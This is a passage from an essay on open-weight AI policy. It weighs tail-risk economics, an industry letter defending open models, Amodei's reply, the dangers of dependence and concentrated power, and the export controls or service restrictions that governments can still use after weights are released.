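where C is how much people can consume and η measures how strongly they dislike risk. If η is 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its present level.

If each further tenfold fall in consumption is ten times less likely than the last but makes a dollar worth 100 times as much, it adds ten times as much as the previous fall to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future. The sum has no limit, which seems to mean that society should give up almost everything today to protect itself. Weitzman showed that something like this can happen when people estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, because their uncertainty about the spread makes the tail heavier. He didn't take the infinite answer literally, but he thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis could be misleading in such cases.

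William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is heavy enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The theorem also implies that society would pay any price to remove even a tiny chance of extinction, which no society does.

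Nordhaus's reply is a good reason not to treat any possible catastrophe as infinitely bad. But if the loss has a limit, the answer depends heavily on that limit, and nobody knows what it should be for open models.

### The case for openness

The most prominent defence of open models is an open letter dated 24 July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that it followed the surprise launch of Kimi K3. The copy published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has well over 200 signatories, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Meta.

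The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their best argument is that keeping AI closed is dangerous too. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and dependence on a few of them creates "a small number of single points of failure". CrowdStrike, one of the signatories, was such a point of failure in 2024, when its faulty update crashed millions of computers. The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that more people can find and fix a model's weaknesses if its weights are public.

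Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models that compete with open ones, which makes their support a little more persuasive.

Open release doesn't automatically remove single points of failure. If thousands of companies build on the same open model, they share its flaws, as log4j's users did. But no single party can switch off all the copies at once, and each company can repair or replace its own.

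Brooks (2025) argues in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce in a less burdensome way. In his view, judging a risk means considering how confident people are in their estimates, as well as the probability and size of the harm. He argues that society wouldn't accept limits on speech or electricity based on a guess, and sees no reason to treat AI differently. He also warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent essential technology from a few firms because only closed models are allowed at the frontier.

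Brooks used to lead public policy at Stability AI, which publishes open image models. In August 2025, he wrote that the best models gave wrongdoers only negligible advantages. GLM-5.3's working exploits have since made that claim hard to defend for hacking. His standard is also difficult to apply to rare disasters, because we may not have confident evidence of how often they happen until several have occurred. Still, he would accept a rule requiring developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and document a decision that takes account of foreseeable risks.

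In *I support it only if it's open source* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests making openness a condition of supporting a new technology. Someone who fears that only billionaires will get life-extending drugs, for instance, could support the research as long as anyone may use and build on the results. Users can also check what an open product does, and they can keep using it even if its maker goes bankrupt or tries to disable it.

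Buterin recognises that giving everyone access to some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, would be disastrous, but he doubts that there are gatekeepers trustworthy enough to control them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large bioweapons programme, and officials misled even their own leaders about it. If a technology is too dangerous for anyone but a gatekeeper to handle, he thinks it may be best not to develop it at all. He wouldn't want to push forward superintelligent AI, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, or weapons.

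That is a serious challenge to companies that build dangerous models and keep them closed. It is less useful as guidance once several companies have built such models, because each developer can then decide only what to do with its own.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called the ones without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

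Amodei supports three other measures. He wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with the letter that open weights increase competition and give customers more control.

He disputes the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology. A very capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well. He wants testing to settle such questions before release.

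This position is reasonable, but Amodei doesn't explain what should happen to an open model that fails its test. MacCarthy argues that reviews have no force unless the government bans the models that fail. Mandatory testing would then amount to a ban on the most dangerous open models. Astral Codex Ten similarly calls Anthropic's support for harmless open models ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. GLM-5.3 arguably had them by the end of August.

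Amodei also concedes that the tests would have to be global, which would require China's agreement. He thinks China may agree to tests for biological weapons, because they threaten China too. Without its agreement, an American rule would not cover the country that produces the strongest open models.

### What can go wrong without open release

Anthropic's June shutdown shows one danger of relying on closed models. Every customer lost access at once because of a dispute between the company and a government, though most customers had no part in it. If hospitals and power companies had depended on those models for urgent work, the damage could have been severe. Customers running an open model on their own machines would have kept their access.

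Concentrated power is a larger danger. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them to dominate other countries or repress its own people. He says the most dangerous model may be one that developers train in secret and give only to an army. Restricting open releases wouldn't prevent this, and could make things worse if it left fewer people outside government with their own capable models.

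Precaution doesn't automatically favour restricting open release, because restriction could help a small group gain permanent control, which would be close to ruin in Taleb's sense. Suppose open release adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophic epidemic, and forbidding it adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of such control. A rule against any risk of ruin would reject both options. Somebody would still have to estimate which danger is greater, and whether a narrower restriction could reduce one without adding much to the other.

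Dependence also grows without a first disaster to make governments react. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of American phone companies that bought cheap Chinese network equipment. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove it from rural networks, but the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and six years later the work still wasn't finished.

Sharma applies the same lesson to open models. A country can keep a downloaded Chinese model forever, but it will soon want the next version, and Chinese companies may also supply the chips and cloud services it runs on. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system, a Chinese model running on Chinese chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Open weights therefore make a country less dependent on a supplier only while the model it already has is good enough.

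China may also restrict future releases. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

### What governments can do after release

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". The weights are a poor chokepoint. Tech Policy Press notes that the US has so far not required export licenses for open models because nobody can contain them once they are public.

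MacCarthy suggests targeting the services people use to get and run models. A US ban could reach Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose computers many users need. He compares such a ban to laws against guns or child pornography, which do a great deal of good even though criminals break them. He admits that a US ban wouldn't reach websites and data centres abroad, and recommends cooperating with China to close that gap.

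These measures would mostly stop people with limited skill and money. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a dangerous ability or only determines who can use it easily. Once weights are published, a restriction usually only determines who can use the ability easily, but that can still be worthwhile. Suppose 2,000 casual criminals would each do $1 million of damage with a model, and five expert groups would each have a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $2 billion from the criminals and $5 billion from the experts. If a ban stops 90 percent of the criminals and 10 percent of the experts, the total falls from $7 billion to $4.7 billion, of which $4.5 billion comes from the experts.

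US law may limit what the government can do. Sharma writes that a ban on downloads might not be lawful, and that every restriction Congress has passed so far, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems, applies to the government's own purchases. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether the US Constitution protects weights as speech, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system.

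Governments can also find out who uses a model so that they can warn those users about a flaw. A joint report in November involving the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The report recommends, among other steps, finding out which models are in use and sharing information about threats. Those steps would help with flaws, as a list of log4j's users would have in 2021, but they wouldn't identify criminals, who won't register their copies.

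Chip controls affect future models more than published ones. A ban on selling advanced chips could make it harder for a developer to train the next dangerous model, but people who already have suitable machines could keep running one that has already been released. Just Security argues more broadly that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed once open releases have spread the technology around the world. After a release, that time mainly helps defenders, who can patch software or prepare for an epidemic while attackers look for another way to run the model.
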